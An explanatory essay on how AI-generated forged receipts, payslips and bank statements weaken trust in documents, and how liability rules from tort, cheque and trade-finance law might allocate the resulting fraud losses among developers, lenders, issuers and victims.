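# Who should bear the cost when generative AI weakens trust in documents

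## What documents prove and what cheap forgery costs

A document serves as evidence when somebody accepts it as proof of a fact, such as a receipt for a purchase, a payslip for an income or a passport for an identity. Lenders, landlords, employers and tax offices rely on documents because they cannot observe these facts themselves. This works only while forging a document costs more than the forgery earns. Generative AI models, which produce text or images from a written request, have cut that cost, and since 2025 they have produced receipts and bank statements that many reviewers take for real. The resulting costs include losses to fraud, extra checking, and harm to honest people when others doubt their genuine documents. Existing and proposed rules would variously place these costs on the companies that build the models, the firms that check documents, the victims, or the public. Comparing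 those rules requires first identifying the costs and their size.

### The parties to a bank statement

A woman applying for a mortgage sends the lender three months of bank statements to show her income. The bank named on them is the issuer. She is the subject, the person they describe. The lender is the relying party, because it will act on them. If a statement is false, there is also a forger, who may be the applicant, a broker working for her, or a stranger using her name.

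A real dispute had all four. *DRN-6113463*, a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against British financial firms, concerns a mortgage application that Santander received from a Mr K with a fake bank statement in it. Mr K was not a customer of the bank named on the statement, and that bank confirmed to Santander that the account was not genuine. Mr K maintained that he had given a broker his real statements and had not known that the broker submitted false information. The named bank could expose the fake with one answer, although it had no money at stake in the loan. No one could tell from the statement who had made it. The party able to stop a forgery at the lowest cost (in law and economics, the least-cost avoider) need not be one that loses by it.

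### Why forgery used to be a poor bargain

An honest applicant can get a genuine bank statement with almost no effort or expense, since her bank produces it anyway. A convincing fake used to take much more of both, and that difference made the statement useful as evidence. Schneier recalls in *Faking Receipts with AI* that forging a receipt once took special paper and printers and, after receipts were computerised, some artistic skill. Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues' *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, a paper from Newcastle University and the software company Sage, describes older forgery as limited by the forger's manual skill, the time required and the difficulty of producing convincing fakes in volume.

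One line of algebra states the forger's choice. Let G be what an accepted document is worth to the forger, p the chance that the relying party accepts it, C the cost of making it in money and effort, and L the harm the forger suffers if caught. Forgery pays when

pG > C + (1 − p)L

Suppose an employee considers claiming $100 for a dinner that never happened. A fake receipt has a 90% chance of passing, and getting caught would be as bad for the employee as losing $300. The expected gain is $90 and the expected penalty is $30, so the fraud is worthwhile only if the time and money spent making the fake are worth less than $60. Most people would value an evening spent with image-editing software at more than that, but typing a request to an AI tool takes under a minute, which is worth far less than $60.

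Easier forgery therefore matters most where the forger's gain, G, is small. A false bank statement that unlocks a mortgage was worth an evening's work long before 2025. Burke and Burke (2026), the founders of Inscribe, which sells document checks to lenders, report in *2026 State of Document Fraud* that online marketplaces sell editable bank statements for under ten dollars. If the price was already that low, lenders were protected from large frauds mostly by the risk of detection and punishment. The main question for lenders is how far AI has raised p, the chance that a forgery goes undetected.

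Practitioners disagree about how easily AI forgeries can be spotted, partly because they spoke at different times. In *Expenses fraud* (November 2025), Ian Pay, head of data analytics at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), had yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool him. Lara (2026), in *What does AI-generated document fraud look like in 2026?*, writes that a year earlier she could recognise an AI-made bank statement within seconds, but that the ones she now reviews need real scrutiny. Lara works for Inscribe, which profits from worry about fakes, while Pay has no such interest. Still, her account is more recent, and the tools improved in between.

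### Four costs

The most visible cost of forgery is the money lost to it, such as a loan that nobody repays or a reimbursement for a dinner that never took place. This loss is smaller than the number of fakes would suggest, because some fakes take nothing from anyone. *AI-generated fake receipts*, by AppZen, which sells software for auditing expense claims, acknowledges that an employee may be recreating a lost receipt for a real purchase.

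Checking documents costs money even if none are forged. Thornton and colleagues expect companies to spend heavily on detection software, security and training, and note that small firms lack the time to examine every transaction. Some documents that reach Lara now need a second reviewer, a comparison with the issuer's usual patterns, or a conversation with the customer. Honest people bear part of this cost through delays. Slower checks would make employees wait longer for reimbursement, and in a survey by the expense-software company Emburse, 51% of American respondents had run up overdraft fees, late-payment charges or card interest during that wait.

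A wrongful refusal happens when a relying party turns away an honest person because it does not believe a genuine document. When fakes are rare, even an accurate check can cause many more wrongful refusals than correct ones. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year with three documents each, and one document in a thousand is an AI-made fake. (Inscribe has flagged a slightly higher share in every month since April 2026.) If the lender's check catches every fake and wrongly flags one genuine document in a hundred, it will flag 30 fakes and about 300 genuine documents, so a lender that refuses everyone it flags will reject about ten genuine documents for each fake.

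A refusal for suspected fraud can affect a person's later credit applications. British lenders report suspected fraud to Cifas, a non-profit organisation that runs the shared National Fraud Database. In the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN-6262790*, Barclays suspected that Miss K's bank statements had been digitally altered, declined her mortgage and reported her to Cifas. She insisted that she had given her broker accurate papers. In another Ombudsman case, *DRN-6045803*, Mr H discovered in 2025, after lenders had declined him for other credit, that NatWest had recorded a marker for false documents against him over a 2022 mortgage application that he said he had never authorised. Neither complaint proves that the applicant was honest. But both applications came before the recent wave of AI-made documents, so the problem already existed, and better fakes are likely to make it worse.

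The remaining cost is transactions that no longer happen. A lender that cannot tell genuine statements from forged ones may stop lending to self-employed people, whose income shows up nowhere else. A landlord may stop considering tenants from abroad. Because no one applies, there are no refusals to complain about or count. Thornton and colleagues predict slower payment cycles and more reluctance to adopt digital ways of working, which is plausible, but they don't measure either effect.

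### How common the new fakes are

The most widely quoted figures on AI-made receipts come from AppZen. None of the fake receipts it flagged in March 2025 were AI-made. The share was about 14% in September 2025, according to Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%, and AI had overtaken the template websites people used before, according to Gaetano's *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (2026). The last figure covers 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, totaling $148,143, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026).

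The AI-generated fake receipts averaged about $100 each, $199 per employee and $851 per company, while template fakes averaged $182. The lower figure for AI would be expected if cheaper fakes make smaller frauds worthwhile, although AppZen attributes it to employees keeping the sums low enough for automatic approval.

Employers don't sue over a fake $100 receipt, because an hour of a lawyer's time usually costs more and they would first have to pay somebody to establish that the receipt was false. Pooling the claims barely helps, because the fakes that the average company in the sample received total $851, probably less than the excess on any insurance policy it holds. A lawsuit against a bank, a software firm or anyone else would be over the same sum. An employer has cheaper remedies, such as refusing the claim or dismissing the employee, but often uses none of them, according to Medius'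 *87% of Finance Professionals Have Ignored Fraudulent Expenses, Reimbursements, or Claims* (2026), a survey by a seller of invoice software. A few employees are worth pursuing. In CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, AppZen's co-founder Kunal Verma describes one who submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and another whose fakes totaled $12,900.

Inscribe's customers are banks, credit unions and other lenders, so its data concern documents with more at stake. It flagged about 6% of all the documents it processed in 2025 as fraudulent, and AI-made documents were less than 5% of those, or at most three in every thousand documents processed. Monthly volume has grown roughly fourfold since its AI detector started in April 2025. Bank statements now account for 23.7% of the documents it flags as AI-made, and payslips and invoices for 13.9% each. Fakes made from templates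 still outnumber AI-made ones by two or three to one, whereas AI-made fakes are well ahead among AppZen's receipts. One reason may be that saving ten dollars on a template matters little to a borrower who hopes for a large loan. Inscribe's count leaves out genuine documents in which somebody has used AI to change a figure or a name. Inscribe cannot yet measure these in aggregate, and Lara finds them consistently harder to catch than documents that AI generated from scratch.

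### What the figures can bear

All of these numbers come from companies that sell detection, and they cover only the fakes those companies caught. The earliest figures in each series need particular caution. AppZen began building a tool to detect chatbot-made receipts after ChatGPT's realistic images appeared, so its zero for March 2025 may partly reflect the lack of such a tool at the time. Burke and Burke acknowledge a similar problem in the late summer of 2025, when changes in how AI tools wrote file data temporarily reduced what Inscribe could catch.

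AI's share of fakes also doesn't measure how often people submit fakes. That share could rise from 14% to 70.8% because AI-made receipts multiplied, because employees who already cheated changed tools, or because the detector improved. Verma calls fake receipts an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts that employees submit. The September 2025 figure, in the middle of the series, is also uncertain. The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025), a New York Times article from that month, gives AppZen's AI share as about 30%, double the figure that the company gave for the same month elsewhere. AppZen may have counted receipts in one case and all fraudulent documents in the other, but neither article explains the difference.

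The same article allows a rough test of whether AI adds fraud or only replaces older methods. In September 2025, AppZen was catching about 30% more fraudulent receipts than in May 2024, or 130 for every 100 it caught before. If 30% of those 130 were AI-made, 39 were AI-made and 91 were of the older kind, so most of the AI-made fakes would be additional. If the AI-made share was 14%, all of them would be. Better detection could account for some of the increase.

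Estimates of how common AI-generated receipts are vary widely. SAP Concur flagged about 1% of the receipts its auditing tool examined as potentially AI-generated, while Expensify detected hundreds a month among millions, which is closer to one in ten thousand. In Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026), a survey of 2,000 British and American workers, 40% of the Americans admitted to making a fake receipt with AI, though about 6% had only recreated a lost one. Even so, the survey is hard to reconcile with Verma's "extremely small percentage" unless the people who fake receipts do so very rarely or almost never get caught, and it seems unwise to base any policy on the survey.

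Sources that do not sell detection software give a better view of losses, though they do not isolate AI. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, collects cases from its members. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud against employers in 143 countries. Losses totalled more than $3.4 billion, the median loss was $104,000, and the frauds typically lasted twelve months before detection. In the association's previous survey, about 13% of cases involved inflated or invented expenses, with a median loss of $50,000. An employee would need about 500 receipts of AppZen's average size to reach that median. The gap arises mostly because the association asks each member for the largest case they have recently investigated, whereas AppZen's data describe ordinary frauds. Neither source gives a total for all such fraud.

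British records show no general surge in false applications. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports a record 220,000 fraud-risk cases for the first half of 2026, but most of them involved stolen identities. The category closest to forged payslips and statements is the false application, in which a genuine person gives false information or omits key details. Those cases fell by 26%, from 8,576 to 6,368, according to Mortgage Soup's *Mortgage fraud rises across every category* (2026), although false loan applications rose by a third to 895 and Cifas members still encounter false bank statements and wage slips. Experian's *Application fraud trends* lists false documents as the main recorded reason in only 3.8% of identity frauds. Like the vendors' data, these counts leave out forgeries that deceive the lender and are never discovered, so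 a fall in recorded cases could mean fewer forgeries or better ones.

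## How to decide who should carry a loss

If a lender can find the forger and recover the money, nobody else needs to pay. Often it cannot, because the forger used a false name, has spent the loan or took too little to justify a lawsuit. Courts or lawmakers then have to decide which of the other parties bears the loss. Economists and lawyers have studied these choices since the 1960s, mostly in cases of road accidents, pollution and straying cattle. Because no rule can undo a past loss, they look mainly at how a rule affects what people do before future losses occur.

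### When the parties can bargain

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) points out that protecting one party from harm also harms the other. In its example, a cattle-raiser's steers trample a neighbouring farmer's crops, and adding a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops a year. If the cattle-raiser must pay for the damage, he keeps the third steer only when it earns him more than $3 beyond its other costs. If he need not pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give the steer up, so keeping it means turning down that money. The herd is the same size under both rules, and the law affects only how much money each man has.

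That result assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase thought very unrealistic. Each party must find the other, state terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Where those steps cost more than the parties would gain from the bargain, the original legal position stays in place, even if a different one would prevent more harm.

Lenders and model developers cannot easily bargain with each other. A lender cannot tell which model its next forger will use, so it does not know which developer to pay to refuse the forger's request. Lenders and the banks that issue statements can identify each other, but 30 lenders and 30 banks would make 900 pairs to negotiate. Each lender would also prefer that another lender pay a bank to make its statements easy to verify, because every lender would benefit. The rule on who first bears the loss will therefore probably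 affect how much fraud succeeds.

### Finding the least-cost avoider

A lawmaker who cannot rely on bargaining can still aim for the result that free bargaining would have produced. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. By that measure, spending £100 to prevent £60 of fraud is a waste. The judge Richard Posner criticised much of the book in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), but credited it with the useful simplification of making the "cheapest cost avoider" legally responsible.

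In a hypothetical example, a lender receives 10,000 loan applications, and 100 of them contain forged bank statements. Each forgery costs the lender £5,000, for a total of £500,000. Three parties could reduce this loss. The model developer could train its model to refuse requests for bank statements, although some forgers would switch to other tools. The lender could check each application more thoroughly. The issuing banks could digitally sign their statements by attaching a code that anyone can check and that no longer matches if someone alters the file.

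| Measure | Who acts | Cost | Forgeries stopped | Fraud prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digitally signed statements | Issuing banks | £50,000 | 90% | £450,000 | £400,000 |
| Checks on applications | Lender | £80,000 | 70% | £350,000 | £270,000 |
| Safeguard in the model | Model developer | £40,000 | 20% | £100,000 | £60,000 |

The model safeguard costs least but also achieves least, so the developer is not the least-cost avoider here. The issuing banks are.

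Each of the three measures saves more than it costs when used alone, but once the banks sign their statements, the other two no longer do. Signing leaves only £50,000 of fraud. If the safeguard still stops a fifth of that, it saves £10,000 and costs £40,000, while the lender's checks would save £35,000 and cost £80,000. A government that required all three measures would prevent £488,000 of fraud at a cost of £170,000. The net gain would be £318,000, which is £82,000 less than signing achieves alone.

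The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that signing stops 90% of forgeries, which requires nearly all banks to do it and lenders to insist on it. If signing stopped less than 60%, more than £200,000 of fraud would remain and the safeguard would be worth having again. The second is that one lender's applications bear the whole cost of the safeguard, although it protects every landlord, insurer and lender who might receive the fake. With more than four lenders of this size, the safeguard would be worth having even with signing in place, provided its cost did not rise with the number of lenders.

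The issuing banks have no money at stake in these loans, so they have no reason of their own to sign their statements. If bargaining were free, the lender would pay them to do it. Signing would save the lender £450,000, and its next best option, its own checks, is worth £270,000, so it would offer the banks up to £180,000 for work that costs them £50,000. Because bargaining is difficult, a lawmaker might instead make banks pay for losses from forgeries of their unsigned statements. The banks would then spend £50,000 on signing to avoid £450,000 in losses.

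Posner's main complaint was that Calabresi condemned existing negligence law, which makes people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, without studying how it worked in practice. Posner cites later research finding that this liability reduces accidents, including road accidents. That research mostly concerns drivers, who may respond to the threat of liability differently from banks or software companies.

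### What counts as reasonable care

Negligence law needs some way of deciding how much care is reasonable. The best-known formula comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case before an American federal appeals court. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines of several barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

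B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. The court held that in a crowded wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents. In the loan example, the expected loss is £50 per application (1% of £5,000). The lender's checks cost £8 per application and reduce the expected loss to £15, saving £35, so a lender that skips them is careless. After the banks sign their statements, the expected loss falls to £5, and the same £8 check would save only £3.50. Skipping it is now reasonable, but a court that applied last year's standard could still punish the lender for doing so.

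The court also divided the damage according to what the barge's attendant could have prevented. He could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, so the company that owned the tug and the company that had hired it had to pay in full for the damage from the collision. But he could have noticed the leak and called for the pumps on two nearby tugs, so the barge's owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. A court could divide the loss from a fraud in a similar way. Suppose a lender pays out a loan in two instalments, and between them the issuing bank warns it that the statement is false. Other parties might share responsibility for the first instalment, but the lender could have prevented the loss of the second on its own.

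To apply Hand's formula, a court must know what precautions cost and how well they work, which outsiders may find hard to establish for an AI model. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed an alternative based on the cheapest cost avoider. The court would identify the party best placed to weigh the precautions against the losses and hold it strictly liable, meaning it would pay for any losses that occurred without proof that it had been careless.

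### How much people do, as well as how carefully

A person can cause harm by doing something carelessly or by doing it very often. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence law deals only with carelessness. A careful driver does not pay for the accidents that happen anyway, and so has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to make a trip. If taxi firms avoid liability by driving carefully, their fares leave out the cost of the injuries that pedestrians still suffer, and people take too many taxis. Strict liability would add that cost to the fare.

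But under strict liability, pedestrians who can count on compensation will walk along dangerous roads too often. Shavell proved that no rule based only on the parties' care and the harm done gives both sides the right incentives. Each side would need to bear the entire loss, which is impossible under a rule that only moves money between them. So lawmakers have to choose which side's behaviour is more important to change.

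In the loan example, a negligence rule would free the developer from liability once it installed the safeguard, even though £400,000 of fraud would still get through, so its subscription price would not reflect that loss. Strict liability would raise the price for everyone, including people who use the model to make birthday cards. A lender that could count on full compensation would accept emailed statements for more types of loan and check them less. Taking less care because someone else will pay is called moral hazard. Changing how lenders accept documents seems easier than reducing everyone's use of image models, which is a reason to leave a substantial part of the loss with lenders.

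Shavell left the costs of running the legal system out of this analysis. For frauds as small as a fake $100 receipt, a crude rule that is cheap to apply may work better than a precise one.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability deters people only to the extent that they have assets to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of a person with assets of $30,000 who risks causing $100,000 of harm. A court may order this person to pay the full $100,000, but they will treat the risk as if the harm were $30,000. Such people take too little care and engage too often in risky activities. Forgers are an obvious case, and so are small developers. Suppose a developer with £30,000 in assets is strictly liable for all the fraud in the loan example. Even with the £40,000 safeguard, £400,000 of fraud would remain, so the developer would go bankrupt either way and has no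 financial reason to install it.

Economists disagree about which rule works better for defendants who cannot pay full damages. Shavell favoured negligence because defendants can escape liability by being careful, which gives them a stronger reason to take care. But his model treats care as an effort that costs no money. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that when care does cost money, strict liability produces more of it, partly because a firm facing possible bankruptcy might otherwise lose the money it spends on precautions to its victims. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, also conclude that negligence can lead to less care than strict liability. AI safeguards cost money, so MacMinn's assumption fits them better.

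Shavell discussed several remedies, each with a weakness:

- **Compulsory liability insurance** makes firms pay for expected losses through their premiums. But if insurers cannot observe how careful a firm is, a fully insured firm has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one.
- **Minimum asset requirements** keep out firms that could not pay, but also some that could cover the losses they are likely to cause. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000.
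- **Liability for a third party** reduces risk if that party has money and can control the person who causes the harm. A developer has some control over a model that runs on its own servers, but little over one that people have downloaded.
- **Safety regulation** applies before any harm occurs, but depends on the regulator knowing which precautions to require. It also does not charge firms for the harm that remains.
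- **Criminal penalties** can deter people who have no money to lose, but are expensive to impose.

If none of these works, a publicly financed fund can compensate victims, and a levy on the firms involved is one way to pay for it.

### Spreading the loss and treating people fairly

The party best able to prevent a loss may be badly placed to absorb it. A £5,000 loss is a minor expense for a large bank, but could be a disaster for a landlord who owns one flat and accepted a forged payslip. Insurance would spread the landlord's loss across many policyholders, but would also weaken the landlord's reason to check documents.

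Suppose that one payslip in a hundred is forged, each forgery costs the landlord £5,000, and a £10 check with the employer would catch 70% of forgeries. A landlord who bears the whole loss avoids an average of £35 in losses per check, so checking is worthwhile. If insurance covers everything above £500, the landlord avoids only £3.50. The landlord would need to bear about £1,430 of each loss for the check to be worth £10. Insurance that leaves the landlord with less than that removes the financial reason to check, unless the insurer can confirm that the landlord checked and make cover depend on it.

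Fairness can also conflict with prevention. Calabresi treated justice as a limit on reducing costs, although Posner complained that he never clearly defined that limit. Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) offers a more definite principle, under which liability depends on how much risk the parties impose on each other and whether either has an excuse. A model that can produce convincing bank statements puts lenders at risk, and lenders impose no comparable risk on its developer. The principle therefore supports placing the loss on the developer, even though the developer's safeguard ranked last in the loan example. The argument is weaker than the one against a driver who hits a pedestrian, because the developer's product harms the lender only if a criminal chooses to misuse it.

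Fletcher's principle gives little reason to charge the issuing banks, because issuing a genuine statement puts nobody at risk. They are the least-cost avoiders only because they hold the records. One compromise would require them to sign statements and have lenders pay for the work. This prevents as much loss as charging the banks would, without treating them as wrongdoers.

Honest applicants have perhaps the strongest claim to protection, but the table leaves them out. If the lender's checks wrongly turned away 1% of the 9,900 honest applicants, 99 people would lose a loan they deserved. An average harm of about £2,700 each would cancel the £270,000 gain from the checks. The lender would bear little of that harm, so it may refuse people too readily.

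### A formal model of developers and users

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares liability for AI developers with liability for the people who use AI. The paper studies AI errors, not forgery. It models an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses advice from an AI system that sometimes states falsehoods with confidence.

The expert chooses between a safe action, which has no payoff and does no harm, and a risky action with a payoff of V. With probability q, the risky action harms a third party by H, which is greater than V, and damages the expert's reputation. The AI system gives advice on whether the risky action would cause harm. Its accuracy, ρ, is the probability that its advice rests on sound information, in which case the advice is correct. Otherwise the advice is no better than a coin toss, so overall it is right with probability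 (1 + ρ)/2. The expert can pay to check the advice, which exposes an error with probability m. The developer can spend money to raise accuracy above a publicly known baseline, but outsiders cannot see how much it spends.

If the expert (the "operator") is liable for the harm, the expert bears all the consequences of the decision and so checks the AI's advice exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers cannot see the improvement and will not pay more for it. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the expert may follow the advice without checking it. The developer also spends less as the expert's checks improve. Checks that catch 80% of errors reduce its incentive to improve accuracy to a fifth of what it would be without them.

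De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be the better rule only if it induces the operator to monitor the AI system and baseline accuracy is neither very low nor very high. If accuracy is very low, nobody uses the system under either rule. Once it is very high, checking adds little, and developer liability is better because it encourages further improvement. The best rule can therefore change as the technology improves. With their illustrative values, their formulas imply that a liable operator would check the advice when baseline accuracy is between about 14% and 89%. But developer liability gives a better overall result from about 65%, even though the operator doesn't check the advice under that rule.

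Another possible rule makes the developer liable only if the expert has checked the advice. This leads to excessive checking, since experts may check only to shift the blame. When the advice is accurate enough that experts stop checking it, the developer escapes liability and stops investing.

Forgery differs from this model because the person operating the AI is the forger. A doctor wants to catch the system's mistakes, while a forger wants a convincing fake and gains from the harm it causes. In the model, better AI makes human checks less necessary, but better image generation makes fakes harder to spot. The finding that developer liability becomes preferable as AI improves therefore does not apply to forgery. The best rule can still change, however, as it did in the loan example when the banks started signing their statements.

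The problem of hidden investment also applies to forgery, where it is worse. De Chiara and colleagues show that if buyers could observe accuracy, operator liability alone would make the developer invest the right amount, because buyers would pay for accuracy. Publishing how often a model refuses to make fake bank statements would not have the same effect, because the lender who benefits from the refusals is not the developer's customer, and a customer who wants a fake would go elsewhere.

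De Chiara and colleagues also assume that both parties can afford to pay, and acknowledge that the best rule would change if either could not. They cite an earlier model by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, which suggests that a manufacturer may need to cover whatever its customers cannot pay for the harm they do to others. That situation, in which customers harm others, is closer to forgery, although the model concerns manufactured products, not AI models.

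The model applies most directly to a lender that uses AI to detect forgeries. The lender is the operator, the verification firm that supplies the software is the developer, and the third party at risk is an applicant whose genuine statement the software flags as fake. If neither company is liable to her, the model predicts that the lender will double-check the flag only to protect its reputation, and that the verification firm will have no incentive to reduce false alarms.

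## Leaving the loss where it falls

If lawmakers make no new rule, the forger owes the money. The victim can sue for its return, and a criminal court can often order repayment. How much these remedies help depends on whose name the forger used. A borrower who sends a lender a false payslip under her own name has still signed a loan agreement, so the lender can sue her for the debt and loses money only if she fails to pay. If a forger borrows in someone else's name, the lender has nobody to sue and keeps the loss, and that person may spend months showing that they never borrowed anything.

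Courts and legislatures have been changing this outcome for certain kinds of documents since the eighteenth century. Their rules for cheques and trade documents show what happens when the law shifts a loss that the forger will not repay, and why it sometimes leaves the loss where it falls.

### The bank that should have known the signature

*Price v Neal* (1762) concerned two bills of exchange, which are written orders telling one person to pay another. Both appeared to be orders from a man named Sutton to Price, but a man named Lee, who was later hanged for forgery, had forged Sutton's name. As Quimbee's *Price v. Neal* recounts, Price paid Neal on the first bill. He wrote "Accepted" on the second before Neal acquired it, and Price's bankers paid that one too. Price sued Neal for the money and lost.

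Lord Mansfield, the judge, reasoned that Price had to satisfy himself that the handwriting was Sutton's before he paid, while Neal had no duty to ask and had given full value for the bills without suspecting anything. Even if neither man had been careless, Mansfield saw no reason to move the loss "from one innocent man upon another innocent man". The rule therefore rests on two ideas, that Price was better placed to spot the forgery and that moving a loss between blameless people achieves nothing.

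The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in 1920 to a document that was entirely false. Sergeant Howard, a finance clerk at Fort Ethan Allen in Vermont, used an official blank form to make out an order on the United States Treasury for $3,571.47. He forged his lieutenant's signature on the front as the person ordering payment, and again on the back as the person receiving it. A local bank cashed the order and passed it to Chase National Bank in New York, which collected the money from the Treasury. The Treasury discovered the forgery two weeks later and asked for its money back. The Court rejected the claim because the Treasury had failed to detect the false signature, and Chase could assume that the Treasury knew its own officer's signature.

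The Treasury could have recovered its payment if the lieutenant had really issued the order and a thief had forged only the endorsement, the signature on the back. Someone else would then have had a better right to the money than the bank that collected it, whereas in Howard's case nobody ever had a right to it.

Today the customer's bank is in Price's position. It normally has to refund money it paid on a forged cheque, since the customer never ordered the payment, and it cannot recover the loss from an innocent bank that collected the cheque. The original reason for this rule has weakened, because American banks clear most cheques without anyone looking at the signature, and the law doesn't treat that as careless where it is normal banking practice. Some legal scholars defend the rule on the ground that those who run a payment system, rather than those who use it, should bear losses nobody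 can prevent. A bank can spread such losses over all its customers. No one runs the system of payslips in the same way, so this defence is hard to extend to a landlord who accepts a false one. The employer named on the payslip has never agreed to guarantee it to strangers, and may not know that the landlord exists.

### Moving the loss towards the careless

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted with small variations, covers the cases that *Price v Neal* leaves open. Its starting rule on who bears the loss depends on how the fraud happened.

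| Fraud | Who usually bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder's signature forged, or whole cheque counterfeit | Account holder's bank | It can compare the cheque with its own records |
| Amount or payee altered on a genuine cheque | Bank that accepted the deposit | It is better placed to inspect the cheque |
| Endorsement forged by a thief | Bank that accepted the deposit | It dealt with the thief |
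| Endorsement forged by an employee trusted with cheques | Employer | It chose and supervises the employee |
| Cheque written to an impostor | Person who wrote it | They dealt with the impostor |

The last two rows come from sections 3-405 and 3-404. The official comment on section 3-405, reproduced by the D.C. Council, explains that an employer is far better placed than a bank to avoid the loss, by choosing and supervising staff. In one of its examples, an accounts clerk changes a supplier's address in the company's computer to her own. The company prints a genuine cheque to the supplier and posts it to her, and she pays it into an account she has opened in the supplier's name. The company bears the loss, even if nobody can prove it was careless. If a janitor, whom the company never trusted with cheques, steals one from a desk, the company can usually recover from the banks unless it was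 careless in leaving the cheque out.

A bank that ignores obvious warnings has to share the loss. In the comment's example, the same clerk steals a very large cheque made out to a well-known national corporation. She tells a bank that she manages a new office for the corporation, and the bank opens an account without asking for proof. Days later it lets her wire the money abroad. A court could make the bank pay all or part of the employer's loss.

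The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 3-406* applies the same idea to carelessness that helps a forger. A person whose lack of ordinary care substantially contributes to a forgery cannot rely on the forgery against someone who paid in good faith. If the payer was careless too, they split the loss according to how much each contributed. Suppose a company leaves blank cheques and its signature stamp in an open reception area, a visitor forges a cheque for $10,000, and the bank pays it despite a warning from its own software. If a court found the company 70% responsible, the company would bear $7,000 and the bank $3,000. The bank has to prove the company's carelessness, and the company then has to prove the bank's.

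Bank customers must also look out for forgeries. Section 4-406, as enacted by the Hawaii State Legislature, gives a customer one year from receiving a statement to report a forged signature or an altered cheque. After that the customer loses the claim, however careless the bank was. This works because the customer can see the forged payment on the statement. A worker whose name appears on a false payslip receives no statement of the loans or tenancies that someone obtained with it.

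Rules that depend on the method of forgery also lead to disputes about which method was used. Dempsey (2026), a community banker, told a congressional hearing about a genuine $118,000 cashier's cheque, a cheque that a bank draws on itself. A thief stole it from the mail in 2023, altered it, and deposited it at a large bank through a company created for the fraud. Dempsey's bank found the alteration within five days, when most of the money had already gone, and demanded repayment, as the rule on altered cheques allows. The large bank replied that the cheque was counterfeit, which would have left Dempsey's bank with the loss.

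Such disputes are hard to settle when only an image of the cheque survives. The Federal Reserve changed its rules to address this in 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Approves ABA-Supported Changes to Reg CC* (2018). If the original is unavailable, the law presumes that someone altered a genuine cheque, unless the evidence indicates otherwise. That favours the account holder's bank, though Dempsey's dispute still arose five years later. A rule for payslips or bank statements that depended on whether a forger had edited a genuine file or generated a new one would raise the same difficulty, because the file may hold no trace of which the forger did.

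The banks' own incentives are also imperfect. Federal law makes banks release deposited money within fixed times, often before their fraud staff have finished checking, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The firm reports over $1.3 billion of losses from cheque fraud in 2023 and 2024, driven largely by stolen mail and by "washing", in which thieves remove the ink from genuine cheques. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9331, would give banks more time to investigate. *Building Momentum* (Anchin, 2026) describes small banks' campaign to change both the federal rules and the commercial code. Their campaign shows that even well-developed rules on who bears a loss don't stop the fraud if another rule forces the careful party to act too quickly.

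### Letters of credit and documents that look right

International trade has a rule that openly tolerates forged documents. An importer who does not trust a distant exporter can ask a bank for a letter of credit, which is a promise to pay once the exporter presents certain papers. These usually include a bill of lading, the carrier's receipt for the cargo, which also entitles its holder to collect the goods.

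Most letters of credit adopt the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) rules known as UCP 600, the *Uniform Customs and Practice for Documentary Credits* (2007). Under these rules, banks deal with documents and not with goods. A bank has at most five banking days to decide, from the documents alone, whether they appear on their face to meet the terms. If they do, it must pay. Under another article, quoted in an ICC expert decision, banks are not responsible for whether a document is genuine or falsified. This is a safe harbour, a rule that frees a party from liability if it carried out specified checks.

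Suppose an importer orders £200,000 of coffee. The exporter ships nothing and presents a forged bill of lading that matches the other papers. The importer's bank checks the papers, pays, and charges the importer. The importer has a claim against the exporter, who has probably vanished. The bank's right to reimbursement is worth less if the importer goes bankrupt. LexisNexis' *Standby Letters Of Credit* (2019) notes that a bank can reduce that risk by holding the bill of lading until the importer pays. A forged bill doesn't protect the bank in this way, so the bank also has some reason to care about forgeries.

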